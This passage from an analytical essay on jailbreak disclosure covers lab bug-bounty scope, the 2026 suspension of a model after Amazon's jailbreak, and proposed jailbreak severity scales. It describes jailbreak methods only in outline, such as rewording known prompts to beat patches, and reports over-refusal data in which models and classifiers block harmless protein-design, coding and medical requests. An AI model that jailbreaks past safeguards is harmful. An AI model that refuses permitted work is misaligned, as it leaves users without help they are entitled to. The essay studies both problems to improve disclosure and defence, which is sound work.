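| OpenAI | No, except in private campaigns | Yes, if it hijacks a user's agent at least half the time | Not listed | Yes, if a flaw exposes proprietary information | OpenAI, March 2026 |
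| Anthropic | Not in the public bounty; by email | Not named | Not named | Not named | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Google | No; through product feedback | Only if it has effects such as changing a victim's account or leaking data | Separate entry in the rules; no copyright findings | Yes, for theft of parameters | Google, March 2025; SecurityWeek, October 2025 |
| Microsoft | – | Paid for a hijacked agent | – | Yes, since 2023 | Piao and colleagues, January 2026; ThreatCluster, undated |
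| Meta | No | – | – | Policy pays it significant attention | Piao and colleagues, January 2026; Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | No; by email | – | – | – | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty programme. It is hard to assess how much a particular jailbreak affects users and to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Duplicates matter because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. If two people get the same prohibited output by asking a model to play different characters, Google has to decide whether they have found one flaw or two. A model may also have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so preventing all of them may be infeasible. Google agreed that jailbreaks do real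 harm and said that it was reconsidering its scope, but it still excluded them from the October 2025 programme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", but argue that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a company that can't prevent every jailbreak may still be able to stop the one somebody has just reported, and a bounty requires only that. Google presumably doesn't expect to find every bug in its Chrome browser either, yet it pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on it, according to SecurityWeek.

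Duplicate reports are a more serious problem, but they don't seem to make jailbreak bounties unworkable. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from several companies, pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, so it must have some way of deciding which ones are new. It pays $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters.

Google prefers that people report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that the thumbs-down button let them complain about a particular answer but not describe a method. They also received no acknowledgement. Both have an interest in better reporting channels, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. But their criticism seems fair, because an engineer can learn little about a technique from one answer it produced.

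### Whether scope follows the victim

One simple hypothesis is that companies accept reports of attacks that hurt them or their customers, and refuse reports of attacks that hurt outsiders. Consistent with this, the acceptance rate is 90 percent for model extraction, which hurts the company, 71 percent for prompt injection, which usually hurts its customers, and 27 percent for jailbreaks, which mostly hurt outsiders.

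Google's criteria fit this hypothesis closely. In 2023, Google accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, but refused reports of forbidden or misleading content that users produced in their own sessions. Google also refused copyright findings, which fits because the rights holders are generally outsiders. Piao and colleagues also found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41 percent of publicly reported AI incidents, while only 5 percent of companies accept reports about such problems. However, the incident figures come largely from press reports, which probably overrepresent harms that make good news stories.

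Hallucinations are an exception to this pattern. They mislead the customer who asked the question, so companies should want to hear about them, but even fewer policies accept reports of them than of jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic make another exception by paying for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons, whose victims would nearly all be outsiders. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for one. This exception is easier to explain, since a disaster traced to a company's model would hurt the company as well. It's unclear whether training-data extraction fits the pattern, because the study's figures don't separate leaks of customers' data from leaks of outsiders' data.

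The lack of a clear fix better explains how companies treat reports of hallucinations. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy, and nobody has a discrete remedy for false answers. But this doesn't easily explain why companies treat prompt injection and jailbreaks differently, because neither has a complete patch. A company can at least limit what a prompt injection does, whereas the harmful part of a jailbreak is the answer itself. The two explanations therefore overlap, and 25 mentions of the two attacks are too few to distinguish between them.

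Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. The most common was insufficient demonstrable impact, with eight instances, followed by expected behaviour with seven, poor reproducibility with five and low risk with four. Only two instances cited the impossibility of patching the flaw. The most common reason supports the victim hypothesis if "impact" means impact on the company's own systems and customers, as it often seems to. Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes findings with "no measurable security impact". That wording would exclude a fraudulent letter written with a jailbroken chatbot, because the letter measurably harms the pensioner who pays the fraudster without affecting the security of the company's software.

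Companies may also fear receiving too many reports, because finding a jailbreak can take no technical skill and paying for every one could attract a flood of them. AI-written reports already overwhelm some organisations, according to SecurityWeek. This is a good reason not to pay for jailbreak reports, but a weaker reason to refuse them. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both invite jailbreak reports by email without promising payment, and Piao and colleagues found eight companies that direct AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.

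Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a less flattering motive, fear of being sued. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If the defrauded pensioner sued, for example, his lawyer could cite an email that had warned the company about the jailbreak six months earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from AI, then retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignores reports because of it.

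Companies are unlikely to publish such a motive, so its absence from their stated reasons is only weak evidence against it. The invitations to send email are stronger evidence, because a company that invites reports is collecting the records it supposedly fears. Fear of liability could more plausibly explain why a company doesn't reply to a report. But the automated reply from SpaceXAI could equally be the result of an understaffed safety team, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge.

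Because companies look for harm to their own systems and customers, how a researcher describes a flaw can affect whether a company accepts the report. Piao and colleagues found that company policies most reliably cover AI flaws defined by what they break, such as controls on access to data, and more often exclude those defined as jailbreaks. A researcher who finds an email that jailbreaks an assistant into forwarding bank statements would therefore do better to report it as theft of customer data than as a new jailbreak, even though the company will need to see the same email either way.

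## Jailbreaks of ordinary restrictions and what users gain from them

A chatbot may refuse to write a rude limerick as firmly as it refuses to write a fraudulent letter, and the same jailbreak may get it to write both. The user is the attacker in each case, but the best way to disclose the jailbreak depends on whether the forbidden output is harmless, could hurt the user, or could hurt someone else.

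### Whom the output can hurt

When a jailbreak produces output that hurts nobody, there are no victims to warn, and delaying publication prevents no harm. For example, a novelist who gets a chatbot to write a gory scene can tell other novelists how she did it. Her main concern should be that the provider might respond with a stricter filter that blocks much more than gory scenes.

Some restricted output mainly hurts the person who asks for it. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a dangerous crash diet and someone finds a jailbreak that produces one. An adult who understands the risk may be entitled to take it, but a fourteen-year-old probably doesn't understand it. Publishing the jailbreak gives it to people who want the diet, and a warning above it is unlikely to stop many of them. The finder would do better to send the wording to the provider and tell the public only that the chatbot can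 still be made to write such diets. Parents and doctors can act on that without knowing the method.

Fraud, harassment and sexual images made without consent hurt identifiable bystanders who, like the pensioners in the earlier example, can do little with a warning. A sexual image can also keep circulating after the provider has blocked the method used to make it. The finder of such a jailbreak should report it privately and keep the working method secret at least until the provider has blocked it. If the provider ignores the report, the finder can say so publicly without giving the jailbreak's wording. Websites that remove such images and banks that stop suspicious payments can also help without knowing the wording.

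These cases are easy to separate only when a jailbreak is narrow. Someone who devised a jailbreak to get limericks may not know what else it unblocks, and can't control who copies it. The finder should therefore decide when to publish based on the worst output the technique reliably produces, which rules out immediate publication for most general techniques.

### How a filter comes to block harmless requests

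Many harmless uses need a jailbreak only because of over-refusal, which can come from the model's own training or from a safety classifier. The classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold the provider chooses.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 requests about computer security come from criminals. With a high threshold, the classifier might stop 6 of these and wrongly block 50 harmless requests. With a low threshold, it might stop 9 and wrongly block 1,000. Because dangerous requests are rare, stopping a few more of them can mean refusing hundreds of honest users.

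According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users, but accepted it so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Anthropic model answers instead, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none.

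The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A wording that gets only slightly past the classifier will unblock requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless, but not the dangerous ones beyond it. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were of this minor kind. If that is right, a wide margin makes the typical jailbreak less dangerous but also gives honest users more reason to want a jailbreak.

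One of these jailbreaks, found by researchers at Amazon, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and led the US government to restrict the model. According to Anthropic, the technique had unblocked only routine defensive work. After the restriction, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company conceded that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

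Providers can also make a filter more accurate instead of just moving its threshold. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. But the improvement came two months after launch, and Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

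### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers first measured over-refusal with collections of safe requests that look unsafe. XSTest, the first of these, had 250 requests written by hand. A model that reacts to the word "kill", for example, can refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 requests, tested 32 models, and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

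Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests to help design proteins. They wrote the requests in groups of three, with the same task but a different target in each. For example, the task might be to design a protein that sticks tightly to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US government list. They call the first version benign and the last dual-use. Each model answered every request five times.

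| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released in 2025) | 32.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

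Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.5. Refusals of dual-use requests could not rise, because Opus 4.5 already refused them all. Almost all refusals by Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few standard messages rather than a judgement on each request. Mistral Large 3 hardly ever refused a benign request, but it doesn't seem to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones well either. When the researchers asked it 15 plainly harmful questions five times each, it refused once.

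The last column of the table scores models higher for refusing dual-use requests, but refusing isn't always right. A protein that sticks to a toxin might help to neutralise it, and these requests came with a legitimate research purpose. Some of the refusals in the 100 percent figure may therefore be over-refusals too.

Protein design is also a specialised subject that providers have reason to guard closely. Across all subjects, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to early Anthropic figures that Tech Jack Solutions reported and described as not independently verified. A particular user's experience could be far from that average. Someone who plans holidays might never notice the classifiers, while a biologist would have met them almost every time at launch. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken with the classifiers on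 can quickly go out of date, because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

### Why people jailbreak

About a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain have tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 adults who used chatbots at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Of those who remembered a refusal, about two-thirds had tried to get around it. Three reasons were about equally common: testing the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting specific information (120). One person was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said they had been "doing nothing wrong" and thought the chatbot had misunderstood.

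The question was broad enough to include people who only rephrased a request, so skilled jailbreakers are presumably much rarer. The survey also doesn't show how many users had bad intentions. A fraudster or a novelist could give "wanting specific information" as a reason, and few fraudsters would admit their purpose in a survey.

More dedicated jailbreakers give similar reasons. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, including an artist, several professors and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might do. The researchers describe the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who discussed jailbreaks openly and then asked them for further contacts, which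 would make criminals hard to recruit.

Some users want a different relationship with the chatbot. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 test prompts built from conversations that users of a social chatbot had posted on a Korean forum. Some users were testing the chatbot, while others tried to "tame" it or start sexual conversations. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people who study attacks on language models said that seeing such conversations shared online was a common reason for taking up the subject.

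Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared over a year and tried them on six models, with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI prohibited. The jailbreaks worked best for political lobbying (86 percent of attempts), legal opinions (79 percent) and pornography (76 percent). These rates show which restrictions were weakest, not what users wanted. Many of the restrictions had little to do with serious crime. For example, a tenant who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a legal opinion mostly risks losing his own case.

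Some people need the blocked answers for their work. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that just asking Fable 5 to write secure code got a user switched to the weaker model. He thought the filter was reacting to words associated with cybersecurity. Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging among the uses its classifiers aren't meant to block, so switching models for these requests is a mistake by the company's own standard.

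Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, objects more strongly. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that attackers can use other models. She is right that the filter burdens people who obey it more than people who don't. But the weaker model still answers defenders' questions. How much the filter slows them depends on how much worse those answers are, which she doesn't measure.

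In its August update, Anthropic promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks and said that all users would see far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms or lab results. Until then, a doctor who asked Fable 5 about a blood test could easily have received an answer from the weaker model.

### What publication gives users and what the fix takes away

A published jailbreak lets honest users get blocked answers until the provider fixes it, which used to take a long time. Shen and colleagues found a highly effective jailbreak that had stayed online for more than 240 days. In November 2023, a ChatGPT update cut the success rate of most of the jailbreaks they had collected to below 10 percent. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48 to 86 percent, so users who could edit a prompt could get blocked answers again.

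Known jailbreaks seem to work less often on newer models. 0DIN found that 130 of the jailbreaks in its collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which was suspended before the test was finished. Stricter safeguards probably provide some protection, though the count doesn't show how much of it came from the wide safety margin.

The fix can leave honest users worse off than before the jailbreak. The 50,000 users in the earlier example each value a jailbreak at 50 cents a month, so they gain $75,000 if the provider takes three months to block it. But the new filter also blocks some harmless coding requests, which costs each of the provider's million users an average of 2 cents a month. If the provider takes six months to make the filter more accurate, users lose $120,000, more than they gained from the jailbreak. If it takes two months, they lose $40,000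 and are still better off overall. In the earlier formula, the gain *u* stops when the provider fixes the jailbreak, but the cost *C* keeps growing until the provider corrects the filter.

These gains and losses also go to different people. Readers of jailbreak forums get the extra answers, while the model becomes less helpful with debugging for a programmer who has never heard of those forums.

A provider's fix also blocks the harmless requests that a jailbreak had unblocked, even if the jailbreak was reported privately. A researcher who reports a harmless jailbreak may therefore hurt other users without helping anyone. This is a reason to include some of those requests in the report and ask the provider to keep allowing them.

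Publication can harm users even more if a government responds by restricting the whole model. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for publishing jailbreaks, said in July 2026 that he had a universal jailbreak but was withholding it for fear that publishing it would get models banned. His claim is unverified. In June he had posted screenshots that he said showed a jailbreak of Fable 5, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that they did not show one.

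A universal jailbreak is plausible. The same month, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. But announcing a discovery that nobody can check takes little effort and can still impress people, so the announcement is weak evidence that Pliny had a universal jailbreak.

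Even if the jailbreak doesn't exist, Pliny's stated reason is interesting because he was worried about users losing their models rather than about what criminals might do with the method. That worry was reasonable after the suspension of Fable 5 in June. But if he has a working jailbreak, telling the provider privately would let it start on a fix before somebody else finds the same method, though a private report can also reach a government.

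### Other ways to get a harmless answer

Honest users would have less need of jailbreaks if they could get past a mistaken refusal another way, such as by asking the provider to reconsider. An appeal like this could suit the novelist, who can wait a day for her gory scene. It would be of little use to a programmer in the middle of a repair, or to a biologist running an automated sequence of tasks, where one refusal stops the whole sequence, as Weidener and colleagues point out.

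Users also can't appeal a refusal they don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over Fable 5 quietly giving weaker answers about AI development. Tech Jack Solutions reports that from 11 June the model notified users when it had handed a request over, and returned a code that developers' programs could read. A program that receives the code can at least try another model or alert a person.

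With verified access, the provider checks who someone is and then relaxes the filter for them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers life-science professionals several Claude models with looser restrictions on biology. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, is available only to selected organisations. For people who qualify, verified access works better than a jailbreak because they don't lose it when the provider fixes the next flaw, and the provider knows whom to hold responsible.

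Many people won't qualify for verified access. Moussouris expects that most organisations that need help with defence will never get access to Mythos, and a novelist has no professional licence to show. People may also have good reasons not to identify themselves, such as when they ask about an illness they have kept secret. Verified access is therefore better suited to professionals who need dangerous information than to ordinary users with harmless requests.

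Adjustable filters would help more of these ordinary users. An adult could allow gore when writing a novel, and the deployer of a children's homework helper could keep limericks clean. Some models are already partly adjustable. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other standing instructions on five models, refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 27 to 87 points for the other companies' models.

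But anyone with the necessary access can write such an instruction, and a fraudster can claim to be a novelist. Adjustable filters are therefore reasonable for output that hurts nobody, and perhaps for adults who accept a risk to themselves. Changing a setting shouldn't unlock sexual images of real people, because the person who changes it can't consent for the person in the picture.

Finally, users could report false refusals as flaws. Anthropic already invites comments on its cybersecurity safeguards by email, but its formal reporting programme for Fable 5 on the bounty platform HackerOne is for jailbreaks. In a programme for false refusals, users could submit the request, the model's answer and an explanation of why the request is harmless. Providers could then test each new filter against a growing collection of requests it should allow.

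Such reports are also much safer to publish, because a finder can usually publish a harmless request in full without giving anyone a way around the filter. The request may reveal something about where the filter's boundary lies, but anyone can learn that by asking the model. Weidener and colleagues published the 141 requests used in their main test but withheld the 15 plainly harmful ones. They replaced each withheld request with a digital fingerprint, so that a researcher who obtains the text through approved channels can check that it is genuine.

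## Rating a jailbreak's danger: the Claude Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, the US government learned of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and, within about a day, imposed rules that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure it. Anthropic, an industry body and CNAS have since proposed scales for rating jailbreaks. A scale could help a provider decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it's less clear that it could help someone who finds a jailbreak decide when to publish it.

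### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and the government hadn't objected.

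Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to share a report on the method. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports.

One official said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,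 according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

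On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. CyberScoop attributes the return to an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

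### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security, according to Axios' sources. Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and told officials that the technique was relatively simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

Anthropic later tested this claim on other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also found the flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

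If the test was fair, Amazon's results gave an attacker nothing new. However, Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong interest in the result, and in its account it doesn't explain how much help the weaker models received. That matters because confirming a flaw in code that somebody has already singled out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

The test also can't show what else the technique might have unblocked. Amazon's researchers reported the flaws they happened to find, and the same wording might have worked on flaws that only Mythos could find. The government may have feared this. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a bypass is alarming because of what the model can do without its safeguards, even if the first results are ordinary.

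Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Kahn (2026, *Fix this code*) that the technique came down to those three words. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask, and she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. She also thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. Security leaders also raised the case in an open letter.

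Moussouris is a well-qualified witness, though she had already criticized restrictions on defenders and received the report from one of the parties. The technique's simplicity also supports both sides. It hardly looks like an attack, since any programmer might type the same request, but if it had unblocked something dangerous, any attacker could have used it.

The dispute is partly about what Fable 5 was supposed to refuse. Anthropic aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. It regards finding flaws that those models can find as mostly useful to defenders, but its classifiers still block many such requests as a safety margin. Amazon had therefore bypassed a real safeguard, but on Anthropic's account that safeguard also blocked requests that were well short of dangerous.

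Another jailbreak of Fable 5 caused no such alarm. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and had extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts for the user. It's hard to compare the danger of the two jailbreaks without the details. But the institute tests models by arrangement with their developers, whereas Amazon's report reached officials as an urgent warning about a model already in public use. That difference may have affected the response as much as the content of the findings did.

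### Whether Anthropic heard first, and whether it refused a fix

The Axios account doesn't make clear whether Amazon told Anthropic before calling the government. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Anthropic at first described the evidence for the jailbreak as "verbal", which suggests it hadn't yet seen a written report. It had one by 15 June, when Kahn published Moussouris's assessment.

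Even if Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic had little time to respond. Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Amazon called the White House, whereas CERT/CC typically gives software vendors 45 days. A finder can have good reason to allow less time when the danger is grave. But if Amazon didn't tell Anthropic at all, it skipped a step that might have produced a fix without a shutdown.

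The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the controls would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic's source described an ultimatum with no explanation of the threat.

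Both accounts may be partly true, because fixing a jailbreak and withdrawing a model are different requests. Anthropic evidently kept Fable 5 running through Friday afternoon, so it declined to withdraw the model when officials first asked. But the classifier that now blocks the technique took more than two weeks of work with the government, and nobody could have trained and tested it in 90 minutes. Whether Anthropic should have paused access depends on what officials told it that morning, and neither side has published a record of those conversations.

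### Who lost from a report to the government

Like coordinated disclosure, a report to a government keeps the method away from most attackers, but the government rather than the vendor decides what happens next. A vendor that receives a private report can repair the product without interrupting its use, while a government may be able to do little except restrict it.

Ordinary users worldwide lost Fable 5 for eighteen full days. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given them to defend their systems. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other partners. Attackers also lost Fable 5, but if Anthropic's test is right, they could have got the same results from several other models.

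Suppose each of a million users values the model at only $1 a month. Eighteen days without it costs them a total of $600,000. In the earlier example, the fifty fraudsters who learned a published jailbreak did $25,000 of harm a month, so they would need two years to do as much damage as the shutdown. In the formula, secrecy kept *k*, the number of new attackers, close to zero, while *C*, the response's cost to honest users, became very large.

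That comparison is unfair to the government if officials had reason to fear an attack on a power grid or a bank. They had to decide before anyone had run Anthropic's test, and a short suspension would be a reasonable way to prevent a disaster. But the people who lost access to the model couldn't judge whether the suspension was justified, because the public had no description of the method until Moussouris gave the gist of it afterwards.

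The episode may also have changed what later finders and companies can expect. One person told Axios that the outcome was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. By August the White House had discussed a framework for assessing such models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor's *View* reports that under the framework, companies are asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The White House didn't plan to publish the details, so finders can't tell what sort of jailbreak would lead the government to restrict a model.

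### Anthropic's severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine a jailbreak's level.

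Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

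Breadth measures how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero. Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort and skill with language models an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. The score is low if this takes skilled prompting and many attempts, and high if the technique works on the first or second try.

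The fourth score, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It is at its maximum if the technique is already public or so easy to find that it might as well be public.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it, so Anthropic calls it a "floor". Reasons to raise it include the discovery of a critical flaw in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others. The floor seems a sensible precaution when companies rate their own products, because they have an incentive to give low ratings, but a company can still set the four scores too low.

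*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on when it is rated. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to log their activity, and it became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would be severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw and the model's help would add nothing.

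By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's test is right. Because the technique is just three ordinary words, it would probably score high for ease of weaponisation and discoverability, but scoring would stop at the first step. If the government was right that the technique reached abilities unique to Mythos, those high scores would push the rating towards the top. Using the scale, the two sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed somebody to run the tests.

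Publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating, provided that the capability gain is above zero. When a researcher posts a technique she had kept to herself, its discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it could create a bad incentive. A company that handles reports in order of severity will put her private report below an identical public one, so if it ignores her for long enough, she can move up the queue by publishing.

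### The Frontier Model Forum and CNAS scales

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework in the autumn. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* says the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

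The Forum's framework is very similar to Anthropic's. It also covers only cyberattacks and compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Each of its four scores runs from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The final rating combines all four, but capability gain limits how high or low it can go.

The top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails might score zero, because criminals already sell that service. A zero means that a company can handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and ordinary software severity ratings, though the Forum stresses that the jailbreak can still be harmful.

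CNAS proposed a third set of measures in June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The measures cover more than cyberattacks and are meant to help a government decide how to respond.

| What the scale measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gets | Capability gain; zero ends the scoring | Capability gain; limits the final rating | Unlocks |
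| Range of uses | Breadth across cyberattacks | Scope; 3 if it works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| Effort or type of use | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or long tasks done by an agent |
| Access to the method | Discoverability | Ease of discovery; 0 if it needs costly computing or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up | Diffusion: who can obtain or reproduce it |
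| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | A response matched to the risk |

Diffusion is the most useful of these measures for a finder, because CNAS distinguishes openly publishing a technique from openly publishing a prompt. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that improves an attack by measuring how often slightly altered requests get through. A reader of the paper still has to run the search to get a working prompt, whereas anyone can copy a prompt that has already been published.

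CNAS also wants the US National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to run a permanent process for jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate it and share the results within the government. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks to, in the worst case, a shutdown. This process might well have spared Fable 5's users the shutdown, because somebody other than Anthropic would have compared the models before the government acted.

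The agencies would also authorise public disclosure, which is a much larger change because people who find software flaws don't normally need a government's permission to publish. An agency that conducts cyber operations might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret, and a government that has just shut down a model might not want to reveal how minor the reason was. CNAS's testing process would be valuable even if the agencies could only advise on publication.

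### Reporting cyber jailbreaks to Anthropic

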